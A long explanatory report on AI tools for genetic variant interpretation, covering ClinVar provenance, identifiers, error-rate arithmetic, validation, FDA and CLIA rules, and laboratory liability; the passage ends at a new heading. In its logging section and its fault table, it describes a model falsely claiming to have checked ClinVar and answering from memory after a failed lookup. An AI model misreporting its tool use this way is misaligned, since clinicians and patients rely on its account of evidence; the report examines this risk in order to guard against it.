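Ravi and colleagues looked for such patients in 3.9 million public Reddit posts. Their system, PRISM, uses a language model to extract the gene, variant and test date from a post, then compares ClinVar's classification at that date with the current one. It identified 11,253 posts about earlier results that might need another look, and 123 possible changes in classification, five of them from uncertain to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Some of these differences may mean only that laboratories disagree, because PRISM compares one laboratory's earlier submission with the current combined classification.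 The team did not contact anyone, but a clinician reviewed 30 draft messages and judged 27 factually sound and only 15 fit to send.

A laboratory that dates its records could make the same comparison without guessing from forum posts. ClinVar publishes new data every week and emails users when the combined classification of a variant they follow changes.

### What ClinVar's stars mean

A provenance record should include the review status as well as the class. ClinVar assigns zero to four stars to the combined record of an inherited variant:

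| Stars | Basis for the classification |
|---|---|
| 4 | A practice guideline |
| 3 | A review by an expert panel |
| 2 | Several submitters who agree and who gave their criteria, with evidence or a public contact |
| 1 | One submitter who met those requirements, or several who did but disagree |
| 0 | No criteria with evidence or a contact, or no classification of this variant on its own |

More stars do not mean that a variant is more likely to be harmful. For example, a variant has two stars if several laboratories agree that it is uncertain. One star can mean either a single opinion or an open disagreement, and the number alone does not show which. Most variants in ClinVar have a report from only one laboratory, so they are unlikely to have more than one star.

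ClinVar combines submissions by rule and doesn't decide which laboratory is right. A guideline or expert panel classification overrides all other submissions, but conflicts between submissions of equal status remain until a submitter changes or withdraws one. Sharo and colleagues describe a variant in the gene ASS1 that five submitters with criteria had called benign or likely benign. Its combined class was still "conflicting" because of one older "uncertain" submission from 2017. An AI tool that reported only the combined class would make this look like an even split. Recording the individual submissions would show the five-to-one majority.

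Sharo and colleagues call such outdated entries "zombie" classifications and suggest that ClinVar either ask submitters to update them or give these entries less weight. ClinGen's *Review Status* now lists a "flagged submission" category with no stars, which may be a way to do this.

### Identifiers that stay with the variant

To find out whether a classification has changed, the laboratory has to find the same variant again, possibly in a database that uses another transcript or genome build. A gene name is not enough to identify the variant. In a test on invented posts, 1,473 posts gave only a gene, and PRISM correctly did not look up a variant for any of them.

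An rsID is better but can still be ambiguous. *Improving the FAIRness and Sustainability of the NHGRI Resources Ecosystem* notes that one rsID can cover several different changes at the same location. If the reference has a G where some people have an A and others have a T, a record with only the rsID doesn't show which change the answer was about.

The ClinGen Allele Registry solves this by aligning a variant description with the reference sequences, finding the other descriptions of the same change across transcripts and genome builds, and giving them all one identifier. It held 2.96 billion variants as of June 2025 (Shah, Farris and colleagues, 2026, *ClinGen API platform for classification of human genetic variants*). A laboratory that stores the identifier can recognise the variant in ClinVar and other databases that use it, even if they describe the variant differently.

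The registry's numbers are arbitrary, so a user has to look them up. *The GA4GH Variation Representation Specification* (Wagner, Babb and colleagues, 2021) introduced VRS, a GA4GH standard in which a program calculates the identifier from the reference sequence, the location and the change. Anyone who starts from the same details gets the same identifier, so if a model invents one or copies it wrongly, recalculating it will reveal the error. An invented registry number, by contrast, might belong to a real but unrelated variant.

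A variant has different VRS identifiers in GRCh37 and GRCh38 because the identifier is calculated partly from the reference sequence. The registry links the two builds and can convert its own identifiers to VRS, so it makes sense to store both the registry and VRS identifiers. Neither is evidence that the tool chose the right variant.

### Logs and a model's own account

The software around the model should write the provenance record. In a system like GeneGPT, the software can save every request and reply word for word. A model generates a sentence like "I checked ClinVar today" the same way it generates the rest of its text, so it can write this without having sent a request. If the log contains no request to ClinVar, the sentence is false.

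PRISM keeps this kind of log. Each stage saves its output to a database, along with the model, prompt version and run that produced it. Ordinary code does the ClinVar lookup, so the model's description is not the only evidence of what the lookup found.

A log proves that a record reached the model, but not that the model used it. Queen and colleagues found that GPT-4o often chose the right criterion but justified it with different evidence than the experts used. A reviewer therefore still has to compare the answer with the raw result.

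People can also attach a source after an answer is written. *AI Editorial Policies* (December 2025), from the public cancer variant database CIViC, gives a hypothetical example in which a contributor asks ChatGPT about the variant TP53 R175H. The citations in the reply turn out to be false, so the contributor finds a real paper that mentions the variant and submits ChatGPT's text with that paper as its source. The text didn't come from the paper, and a log would show that nobody had retrieved the paper when ChatGPT wrote the answer.

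Citations by human experts can be just as hard to follow. *A Pilot Meta-research on Evolving Evidence Behind Genetic Variant (Re)Classification* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined 339 citations in ClinVar for seven variants in the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. In 41 cases the cited paper did not mention the variant, and in another 99 it mentioned the variant without classifying it. Some of these papers may have supported part of the reasoning, and laboratories also use unpublished data. The seven variants were all reclassified VUSs, so they may not be typical. Even so, a later reader often can't tell from a citation alone what the evidence was.

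Saving the relevant passage is safer. ClinGen's Linked Data Hub stores dated excerpts of the evidence with permanent links, so a reader can see what a curator saw at the time. ClinGen also keeps every version of its expert panels' published classifications.

### AI-written text in databases

A complete log leads back to a database entry, but an AI model may have written that entry. Google's language model ProtNLM has added more than 40 million annotations to the protein database UniProt, according to EMBL's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*. These went to unreviewed entries that the usual automatic systems couldn't annotate, according to the EMBL-EBI version of the article. UniProt (2022) published a notebook with evidence of the model's accuracy to help users decide how much to trust it. InterPro's *AI-generated descriptions* reports that InterPro, a database of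 protein families, has used a language model to describe about 5,500 families.

These annotations can be useful, especially for proteins that nobody has studied. The danger is circular confirmation, where one model writes an annotation, a second model retrieves it, and a user takes the second answer as confirming the first. AI crawlers already make about 2.4% of the requests to ClinGen's services, and Shah and colleagues expect AI tools to both read from the Linked Data Hub and store their results in it. Models also learn from database text. BWH Genetics' *Cassa Lab Publishes New AI Study in Genome Medicine* (2026) describes ClinVar-BERT, a language model trained on free-text variant summaries. If laboratories write those summaries with AI, such a model will partly learn from other models' output.

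Errors spread between databases this way before language models existed. In 2016 a semi-automated process copied a variant in the gene MMAB from a table into ClinVar as pathogenic. The evidence was two patients who each carried the same three variants, so any of the three could have been responsible. Sharo and colleagues point out that about 1% of gene copies in people of African ancestry carry this variant. If it caused the disease, about one in 10,000 people in this group would be ill (0.01 × 0.01), but the disease affects fewer than one in 50,000 births and is no more common in this group. Other laboratories later called the variant uncertain or benign.

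A wrong entry can also affect how laboratories classify new variants. A variant that meets PS1 (the same amino acid change as an established pathogenic variant) and PM2 has six points and is classified as "likely pathogenic". If the established variant was misclassified, only the two points for PM2 are valid, and the new variant should be classified as uncertain. Prediction programs trained on the same database may appear to support the mistake.

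To keep such errors out, CIViC prohibits entries written entirely or mainly by AI, unchecked AI citations, and bulk AI submissions without approval. Curators may use AI to draft a summary if they have read the paper and check every point against it. However, they don't have to declare this when they submit, so a later reader may not be able to tell which entries began as AI drafts.

A limited search found no equivalent policy from ClinVar, UniProt or NCBI. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) addresses a different problem, the privacy of genomic data. ClinVar's requirements for a star cover criteria, evidence and contact details, but not whether a person or a model wrote the summary, so an AI-written summary could presumably earn a star.

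UniProt's evidence labels are more helpful. An answer in the forum discussion *Where/how do proteins with "-like" in their names get their names?* explains that they distinguish expert-reviewed annotations from automatic ones and from information imported from other databases. An AI tool should store the label with the annotation. But "imported" may only mean that UniProt copied a name from a sequence archive, where submitters choose the names. If a submitter got the name from a chatbot, the label wouldn't show it. A tool that cites both UniProt and the archive for that name is citing the same source twice.

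## How reliable an answer must be for each use

A tool that is right 98% of the time is good enough to suggest which gene to read about next, but not to fill in patients' reports without anyone checking its answers. The tolerable error rate depends on the context of use, meaning the question the answer will help decide and how much weight the answer will carry. Simple probability can be used to calculate how many errors to expect and how much testing it takes to rule them out.

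### From one answer to a hundred

If each answer has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that 100 answers are all right is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 87%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Accuracy per answer | At least one error in 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
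| 99% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance of any error in 100 answers below 5%, a tool needs an accuracy of about 99.95%.

Errors often occur together. A tool that reads positions from the wrong genome build may get a whole batch wrong. In the extreme case, where every batch of 100 is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 98% accuracy means only 2% of batches contain an error. The average is still two errors per 100 answers, but they are much easier to find. Checking any one answer exposes an entirely wrong batch, whereas if two errors are scattered among 100 answers, checking five answers finds at least one error only about 10% of the time.

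### What a perfect test score proves

SeqSnap, the database-connected system that Shang and colleagues built, answered all 100 questions correctly in three GeneTuring modules. If its true error rate on such questions were 3%, it would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.97^100). A perfect score on 100 questions therefore shows only that the error rate is below about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 50 questions, the number in each of GeneGPT's tasks, the limit is about 6%.

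If a tool answers every test question correctly, the upper limit on its error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of questions. Showing an error rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 questions with no mistakes, or about 4,700 with one mistake.

This calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask, and that no question is repeated. Shang and colleagues asked each question three times, but 300 right answers to 100 questions are weaker evidence than right answers to 300 different questions, because a system that finds a record once will probably find it again.

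### What a reviewer adds

If a reviewer catches 90% of errors, a 2% error rate falls to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one error remaining in 100 answers falls from 87% to 18%. The 90% is an assumption, since there is little evidence on how well people catch AI errors about genes.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer never changes a right answer to a wrong one. If the reviewer does this to 1% of the right answers, the final error rate is about 1.2% instead of 0.2%.

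Some errors are also easier to catch than others. Suppose that 80% of a tool's errors are invented gene symbols, which the reviewer always catches, and 20% are plausible but wrong positions, of which the reviewer catches half. The reviewer catches 90% of all errors, but every remaining error is a plausible but wrong position.

### When to answer and when to abstain

Suppose a right answer gains one unit, a wrong answer loses L units, and abstaining scores zero. If the tool's chance of being right is p, the average result of answering is p − (1 − p) × L. Answering is better than abstaining only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L).

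| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Confidence needed to answer | Right answers in a row that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 29 |
| 99 | 99% | 299 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

The last column uses 95% confidence again and treats all the tool's answers as equally reliable.

GeneTuring's overall score corresponds to the first row, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. The 90% threshold for "likely pathogenic" corresponds to the second row. It would be the right threshold for action if acting on a benign variant did nine times as much harm as acting on a pathogenic one did good, though the ACMG/AMP committee did not derive it that way.

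Abstaining can also cause harm, for example when a newborn is seriously ill and treatment can't wait. If that harm is c units, the threshold falls to (L − c) ÷ (1 + L). With L at 9 and c at 1, the tool should answer when its confidence is above 80%.

The formula needs a true probability, and a model's stated confidence may not be one. A laboratory can check by grouping past answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. If only 80% of the answers marked "99% sure" were right, the laboratory should treat that mark as meaning 80% sure.

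### From a hypothesis to a patient's report

When a researcher wants ideas, L can be well below 1. If a good suggestion is worth ten times the effort wasted on a bad one, L is 0.1 and the threshold is 9%. The reanalysis of unsolved cases with OpenAI's model had an even lower success rate, about one diagnosis for every 21 cases, but this was acceptable because experts reviewed each proposal before it could reach a family.

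Answers used to order reagents must be more accurate than the reagents' price suggests. Suppose that asking a tool for a primer sequence saves ten minutes, and a wrong sequence wastes a 40-hour week. The loss is then 240 times the saving (L = 240), so the tool has to be right 99.6% of the time to be worth using. It makes more sense to spend one of the ten minutes on a sequence search and a simulated PCR, which would catch many of the wrong sequences before anyone orders them.

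If a tool helps to select trial participants, its errors affect both the patients and the trial's result. Patients wrongly included may receive a drug that can't help them, and those wrongly excluded may lose a chance of treatment. If a drug works only in people with a certain variant and 10% of the participants don't have it, the average benefit in the trial falls to 90% of what it would be if they all did. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the average benefit, so the trial needs about 23% more people (1 ÷ 0.9²) to detect it.

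For a patient's report, the threshold also depends on who takes the test. If a laboratory screens 10,000 healthy people, of whom 100 have a pathogenic variant in the genes tested, a tool that finds all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 would produce 99 false positives. The tool would be correct for 99% of the people screened, yet about half of its positive reports would be false. In a clinic where half of the patients have a pathogenic variant, only about 1% of the same tool's positive reports would be false.

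### Why an average score is not enough

Two tools can have the same accuracy and do very different amounts of harm. Suppose each makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers. Each of the first tool's errors is a missing gene alias, counted as one unit of harm. The second tool makes 19 such errors and reports one benign variant as pathogenic, counted as 1,000 units. The total harm is 20 units for the first tool and 1,019 for the second. A laboratory therefore needs a separate limit for each serious kind of error as well as an overall pass mark.

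An average can also hide a group of questions that a tool answers badly. If a tool gets 99.5% of 900 questions about well-known genes right but 15 of 100 questions about little-studied genes wrong, it still averages 98%. A family whose disease involves a little-studied gene faces the 15% error rate. GPT-5's scores on such genes show that the gap can be large.

GeneTuring doesn't report accuracy by ancestry, so its scores can't show whether a tool makes more mistakes about variants found mainly in people whose ancestry is rare in genetic databases, such as people of African descent. The heart disease variants that laboratories wrongly reported are a reason to check each group separately. But showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 right answers in a row for each group, and many rare genes don't have 300 variants with an agreed classification. For those genes, a laboratory can't prove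 that a tool is reliable enough, so a specialist should do the work.

A score applies only to the version of the model and database that was tested. Repeating a fixed set of 100 questions after each update is an easy precaution. If an update raises the error rate on such questions to 3%, there is a 95% chance that at least one answer will be wrong. If the rate rises only to 0.5%, the chance is 39%, so a test this short detects large increases in errors much more reliably than small ones. Someone also has to update the expected answers, or correct new classifications will be marked as errors.

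### Rules for clinical laboratories

US laboratories that test human samples for diagnosis or treatment must follow rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). A laboratory that uses an unmodified test cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must show that it can match the manufacturer's stated performance. If it modifies a test or develops its own, it must establish the performance itself before reporting patients' results. ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, also requires validation of methods that a laboratory designs or modifies, and of its information systems, including changes to them.

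These rules predate the use of chatbots in laboratories and contain no procedure for validating one. They are about the quality of the reported result, though, so it is reasonable to include an AI tool in the validation if it affects that result. CLIA's measures of performance translate fairly well:

| Property of a test | What a laboratory could check in an answering tool |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its answers match dated database records or expert panels' classifications |
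| Precision | It gives the same answer on different days and to different wordings |
| Analytical sensitivity | It finds a variant in a record or paper that contains it |
| Analytical specificity | It reports nothing when the variant is absent, and doesn't confuse similar names |
| Reportable range | It answers only about the genes and kinds of question that the laboratory has tested |

A chemical test should give nearly the same reading when repeated, but a language model can word its answer differently each time and sometimes change the substance. To measure the model's precision, the laboratory has to decide in advance which differences count as errors.

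The reportable range is probably the most useful of these ideas for AI. A blood test can only measure values within a certain range, and the laboratory doesn't report a precise number outside it. A chatbot will usually try to answer a question about any gene, so the laboratory has to set the limit itself, for example with software that blocks questions about untested genes.

CLIA doesn't cover research laboratories that return no individual results to patients or doctors, and it doesn't cover a patient who asks a chatbot at home. In both cases, nobody has to validate the tool for the question before the user acts on its answer.

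### The FDA framework for drug development

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Here they are for an invented trial in which an AI tool reads laboratory reports to find patients with a harmful variant in GENE1:

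1. Define the question. Does this patient have a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in GENE1?
2. Define the context of use. The tool reads the report and proposes an answer, and a specialist classifies the variant separately.
3. Assess the risk of a wrong decision.
4. Plan how to show that the tool is credible for this use, including the test cases and the pass mark.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
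7. Decide whether the tool is adequate for this use.

The risk in step 3 combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. In one FDA example, an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both influence and consequences are high, so the risk is high. In another, an AI system checks the fill level of every vial of an injected drug. A wrong volume would be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

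Additional evidence reduces the model's influence but doesn't make a wrong decision less serious. In the GENE1 trial, the specialist's separate classification would reduce that influence. A specialist who only read and approved the tool's summary would reduce it much less, because both opinions would rest on the same evidence. The treatment assignments in the Duke trials would probably have counted as high-risk under this scheme, even though the ethics board considered the risk low.

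The draft recommends stricter pass marks and more detailed documentation for riskier uses, but doesn't set an accuracy figure. A company could use the calculations above to propose one. For instance, showing that a tool meets a limit of 1% wrong selections would take about 300 test reports without an error.

The draft doesn't cover drug discovery, or office work such as drafting a submission if the work doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. A tool that suggests new drug targets is therefore exempt, while one that selects participants for a trial supporting an application is probably covered. It is less clear whether the draft covers AI that designs primers for a laboratory safety study. The FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure.

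The framework is not binding. In mid-2026, the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described the document as a draft, and a limited search found no final version by early December. The page also lists ten guiding principles for AI in drug development, which the FDA wrote with the European Medicines Agency and published in January 2026.

The timing of a final version is hard to predict. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have left, although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority. A search for a final version should include both "AI" and "SI", because the FDA (2026) has begun to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under an executive order.

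### Narrowing the tool

Making a tool answer fewer questions is often easier than proving that it can answer all of them. Suppose that a tool gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong. If it withholds the 100 answers with the lowest confidence, and 16 of those are wrong, four errors remain among 900 answers, a rate of 0.44%. The user also loses 84 right answers. By the earlier rule, this trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as a right one does good (84 ÷ 16).

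A stricter option is to write all the answers in advance. If a chatbot has 200 possible replies, experts can read every one before a patient sees it, so nobody has to estimate the rate of false statements from a sample. The chatbot can still give the wrong reply to a question, and the replies can go out of date. It also can't answer questions that its developers didn't foresee.

Chatbots for inherited cancer risk often follow a script. *Promoting Family Communication for Cascade Cancer Genetic Testing With Relational Agent Role-Play* describes GRACE, an animated character that helps patients talk to relatives about testing. Its developers scripted its dialogue so that experts could review it for accuracy and safety. In the BRIDGE trial of more than 3,000 participants, a scripted chatbot replaced the first appointment with a genetic counsellor, according to ecancer's *Can chatbots help with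 genetic testing for cancer risk*.

Most chatbots for cancer genetic risk assessment do not perform the harder task of explaining a test result. *Metrics Used for the Evaluation of Chatbots Providing Cancer Genetic Risk Assessment* groups 14 systems by purpose, and only one of them educated people both before and after a genetic test. The others collected family histories, estimated risk or prepared people for testing.

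A trial reported in October 2026 tested AYA-RISE, a chatbot that explains inherited cancer risk to patients aged 12 to 24. The 106 participants all had such a risk. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Intervention For AYAS With Cancer Risk Syndromes (AYA-RISE)*, researchers randomly assigned patients to a normal clinic visit or to the same visit plus the chatbot, and everyone knew which group each patient was in. The trial therefore tested the chatbot as an addition to genetic counselling, not as a replacement.

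The chatbot in Tundra Space's *Intervention For AYAS With Cancer Risk Syndromes* gives answers that people wrote in advance. According to the registration details, its text "was created by real people". A good result would support giving patients expert-written text in a chat window, but it would not show that a language model can safely write its own explanations of their risk.

A limited search found figures from the pilot study but no detailed results from the trial. Kamihara and colleagues wrote content for nine inherited syndromes and built the pilot version on Gia, a chatbot from the testing company Invitae. The share of patients who correctly reported their lifetime cancer risk rose from 20% before the clinic visit to 90% after the visit and the chat. At that point, 40% of patients did not correctly report their risk of cancer by age 30. Distress did not change significantly. The pilot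 was probably very small, since every reported percentage would fit a group of ten. It also had no comparison group, so the clinic visit may explain some or all of the improvement.

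## Who is accountable when the AI uses tools

When a language model answers from memory, only a few parties could be at fault for a false answer: the company that trained it, whoever offered it for this use, and the person who relied on it. When the model consults a database, more parties are involved. For example, a doctor might type a question into a hospital's assistant, which runs on one company's model. A second company's connector (the software that carries requests and replies between a model and a database) then fetches a ClinVar record that a laboratory abroad submitted years ago. If the patient gets the wrong treatment, any of these parties may have made the mistake, and each can blame another.

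The extra steps also leave evidence. A saved query with the wrong genome build shows what went wrong and whose software wrote it, whereas people usually can't tell why a model recalled the wrong chromosome.

### Faults and parties

The last column of this table is about patient care in the United States. It is an inference from general malpractice law and laboratory rules, because none of the rulings described below involved an AI tool.

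| Fault | Evidence that reveals it | Who could best prevent it | Who is probably answerable now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database record is wrong | The answer matches the record, but the studies behind the record don't support it | The laboratory that submitted the record | The laboratory or doctor who relied on it |
| The connector reads an old copy or cuts the reply short | The release date, or a saved reply longer than the text the model received | Whoever runs the connector | The laboratory or doctor, who may have a contract claim against the vendor |
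| The query has the wrong gene, build, transcript or species | The saved query | The tool's developer, or the user if the question was ambiguous | The laboratory or doctor |
| The model misreads the record | The saved reply contradicts the answer | The developers of the model and the tool | The professional who approved the answer; the developers' liability is unsettled |
| The model answers from memory after a failed lookup | The log has no request, or an empty reply | The tool's developer, by blocking answers that have no record behind them | The professional who approved the answer; the developers' liability is unsettled |
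| A professional gives a correct answer too much weight | The report or the patient's chart | The laboratory director or doctor | The laboratory director or doctor |
| The result never reaches the treating doctor | Fax, mail and file records | The laboratory and the doctor who ordered the test | Whoever had the duty to pass it on, which is often disputed |
| A patient acts on a chatbot's answer alone | The conversation | The chatbot's developer and the patient | In practice mostly the patient; the developer's liability is unsettled |

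For the software faults, the party best able to prevent a mistake is often not the one answerable for it. In the hypothetical GENE1 report, the tool searched a ten-month-old copy of ClinVar. If the laboratory maintained that copy, it could have prevented the error and is also answerable for it. If a vendor supplied the copy and described it as current, the vendor could have prevented the error, but the laboratory still issued the report.

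### What each party accepts

The database operators accept very little responsibility. ClinVar's website warns that its information is not for direct diagnostic use or medical decisions unless a genetics professional reviews it, and that NIH does not independently verify submissions. ClinVar has about 6.8 million submissions from 3,332 submitters, so verifying them all would take a lot of work. OMIM is intended mainly for doctors, researchers and advanced students, and its operators urge people with questions about their own health to see a physician. NCBI, which runs ClinVar, publishes its data under a general US government notice that disclaims legal liability for accuracy and completeness.

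These notices work best when a person views the web page. A connector may fetch only the data fields, in which case the warning reaches neither the model nor the user.

AI developers also make users responsible for checking the output. OpenAI introduced a space for sharing medical records in July 2026, as CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports, and hundreds of millions of people a week already ask ChatGPT for health advice. When OpenAI first announced a health space that January, it said the feature was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not for diagnosis or treatment. Its general terms also make users responsible for evaluating the output and warn against using it in place of professional advice. A person who uploads a genetic report will naturally ask what the result means, which is close to asking for a diagnosis.

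Under the federal CLIA rules, the director of a clinical laboratory that does complex testing remains responsible for any tasks they delegate. The director must ensure that reports include the information needed to interpret them and that someone is available to discuss results with the doctors who order tests. If the laboratory finds an error in a report, it must promptly notify whoever ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep both versions. These duties apply whether a person or a program drafted the report.

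The treating doctor's duty comes mainly from state malpractice law, which requires doctors to act as a reasonably prudent professional would in similar circumstances. There is little evidence yet of what a prudent doctor does with an AI answer about a variant. Following the answer without opening the record would be hard to defend if the record was one click away and contradicted it.

### Williams v. Quest Diagnostics

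Courts have already dealt with a death that followed a disputed variant report, though no AI was involved. The facts here come from the final ruling, *Belser v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina, 2020). The case's name had changed because someone else had taken over as the estate's representative.

A boy in South Carolina began having seizures in December 2005, at about four months old. By August 2006 his neurologist suspected Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that variants in the gene SCN1A often cause. In December 2006 he started taking carbamazepine, a sodium channel blocker that doctors are supposed to avoid in Dravet syndrome. The neurologist considered it the best choice because two other drugs had failed and the diagnosis was uncertain.

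A geneticist in Atlanta then recommended an SCN1A test, and Athena Diagnostics, later owned by Quest, carried it out. On 30 June 2007 Athena reported a variant of uncertain significance and sent the report to the geneticist by fax and mail. The boy died after a seizure in January 2008. His mother, Amy Williams, first saw the report in September 2014, by which time Athena classified the variant as pathogenic. She sued in 2016.

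Her side argued that Athena should have called the variant pathogenic from the start. One of her experts, Robert Cook-Deegan, cited a March 2007 paper that linked the variant to the disease. Three of its authors worked at Athena. Athena's internal list of variants had a question mark beside this one in 2006 and marked it as disease-causing in April 2009, citing the same 2007 paper. Cook-Deegan concluded that nobody had updated the list, which he considered a clerical failure.

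Athena replied that in 2007 it knew of only one other patient with the variant. That patient's parents apparently didn't carry it, which would be strong evidence if they were the biological parents, but nobody had confirmed paternity. The laboratory's expert, who ran a similar laboratory in Philadelphia, judged the uncertain classification correct for its time. Most specialists who commented publicly agreed, according to Robert Resta's article *What A Mess* (The DNA Exchange, 2020).

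The judge ruled for the laboratory. There was no evidence that the neurologist had received the report, so its wording could not have affected the treatment. The judge also held that no reasonable jury could find the classification wrong, or treat any error in it as clerical. In her view, noticing that a paper exists is administrative, but deciding whether it is reliable and relevant takes professional judgement.

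The difference between the two kinds of error affects how long a patient has to sue. South Carolina bars malpractice suits more than six years after the event, even if the patient discovers the error later. For a report issued in June 2007, that period ended in June 2013, more than a year before Williams saw the report. The limit could protect Athena only if a laboratory counts as a health care provider. In *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (2018), four of the five justices of the South Carolina Supreme Court decided that a laboratory counts when it tests for an existing disease at a treating doctor's request. The dissenting justice thought the category should cover only those who treat patients face to face.

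An AI tool would make it harder to distinguish clerical error from judgement. If the tool uses an old list of variants, it has made something like a clerical error. If it processes the 2007 paper and treats one patient as insufficient evidence, it has done what the judge called professional judgement, although no professional exercised it. The 2018 ruling doesn't cover that situation, and it doesn't clearly apply when a patient asks a chatbot directly, because no doctor requested the answer.

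The case also depended on old records, because without dated lists neither side could have shown what Athena knew in 2007. The laboratory handed over its internal lists in January 2020, almost four years after the suit began, and Cook-Deegan's argument relies mainly on them.

Even a perfect classification might not have changed the boy's treatment, because the report didn't reach the neurologist. The right decision also wasn't obvious from the uncertain result. Jilliane Sotelo, a reader of Resta's article, asked whether the doctor would have been just as liable if he had stopped the drug because of an uncertain variant and the boy had then died of a seizure.

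Laboratories have won in similar circumstances elsewhere. GRSM, a law firm, describes a suit against a laboratory it defended. The laboratory had reclassified a variant in the gene ABCD1 as "likely pathogenic" only after a child was born with the related disease, X-ALD. The trial court dismissed all the claims, and the parents appealed. This account comes from the defence lawyers, but both outcomes suggest that a laboratory can defend a classification that was reasonable at the time, even if later evidence overturns it.

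That leaves open who should tell the patient about the later evidence. *Genetic Duties* (Roberts and Foulkes, 2020) begins with an imagined woman who skips extra cancer screening because of a reassuring BRCA test in 2010. Ten years later she has advanced breast cancer, and a second test is positive. An AI tool that rechecks old results could find many such patients, which would make it harder for a laboratory to argue that looking for them is impractical.

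### When US law treats the software as a device

Medical software is subject to FDA oversight if it counts as a medical device, and federal law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the exemption. The software must meet all four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern of such signals.
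2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a single test result or a published study.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

Many genomic tools fail the first condition. The FDA counts a genetic sequence as a pattern, and also a VCF file that lists a patient's variants. Software that analyses either one to find variants, or to judge what they mean for the patient, is therefore a device, even if a specialist reviews every result. These examples come from the guidance:

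| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Reads a patient's VCF file and recommends approved treatments | Device |
| Lists approved lung cancer drugs after a doctor enters the mutation found by an FDA-authorised EGFR test | Not a device |
| Uses BRCA1 status, family history and earlier mammograms to suggest that a doctor consider more screening | Not a device |
| Predicts heart disease partly from genomic data with no established relevance | Device |
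| Gives recommendations to patients or caregivers | Device |

The "not a device" answers apply only if the software also meets the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that the software identify its sources, for example with a guideline's date or version, and point out missing data. In another example, a tool that ranks depression treatments from a database of studies is a device because the doctor can't see the full studies or tell which ones best match the patient. A genomic tool that gave a variant's class without the record behind it would have much the same problem. Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition because the doctor has no time to review anything.

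None of the examples is a general-purpose chatbot, and some ordinary questions don't clearly match any of them. For example, a doctor might copy one variant from a laboratory's report and ask a chatbot what it means. This single result resembles the medical information in the EGFR example, but that example involves an FDA-authorised test used for its authorised purpose, and many genetic tests have no such authorisation. The developer's intended use also matters, and a disclaimer may not settle what that use is, because the FDA can also look at how a company designs and markets its software.

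The guidance is not binding, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software, including some that patients use. Who pays when a patient is harmed depends mostly on state law, not on whether the tool is a device, and US courts have not agreed on whether software is a product for liability purposes.

### Tests that laboratories develop themselves

In May 2024, the FDA tried to extend its oversight to laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and uses. Its rule would have phased in device requirements for most of these tests over four years. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule on 31 March 2025, holding that the tests are not devices and that the FDA had exceeded its authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)*.

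The court compared a laboratory-developed test to surgery, reasoning that an operation to insert a pacemaker does not become a device just because the surgeon uses instruments, as quoted in CAP Today's *U.S. District Court vacates FDA LDT final rule*. The FDA did not appeal, MedTech Dive reports, and the tests remain under CLIA, which the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services enforce.

In September 2025, the FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) restored the old wording of the agency's regulation. The FDA estimated that vacating the 2024 rule would save about $1.4 billion a year and forgo benefits worth about $3.7 billion. The ranges around those figures overlap, so the net effect could be a gain or a loss.

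The ruling does not exempt every AI tool in a laboratory. In the court's comparison, a surgeon's instruments can be devices even though the operation isn't. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) advises that software inside such a test may fall under FDA oversight independently of the test. A vendor that sells variant-interpretation software to laboratories therefore has little reason to assume its product is exempt. A laboratory that builds a tool for its own reports has a stronger argument that the tool is part of its service.

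In the Williams case, the judge noted that private individuals, including patients, can't sue under CLIA. She also dismissed the claim under South Carolina's unfair trade practices law, partly because that law exempts conduct that another regulator supervises.

### European law

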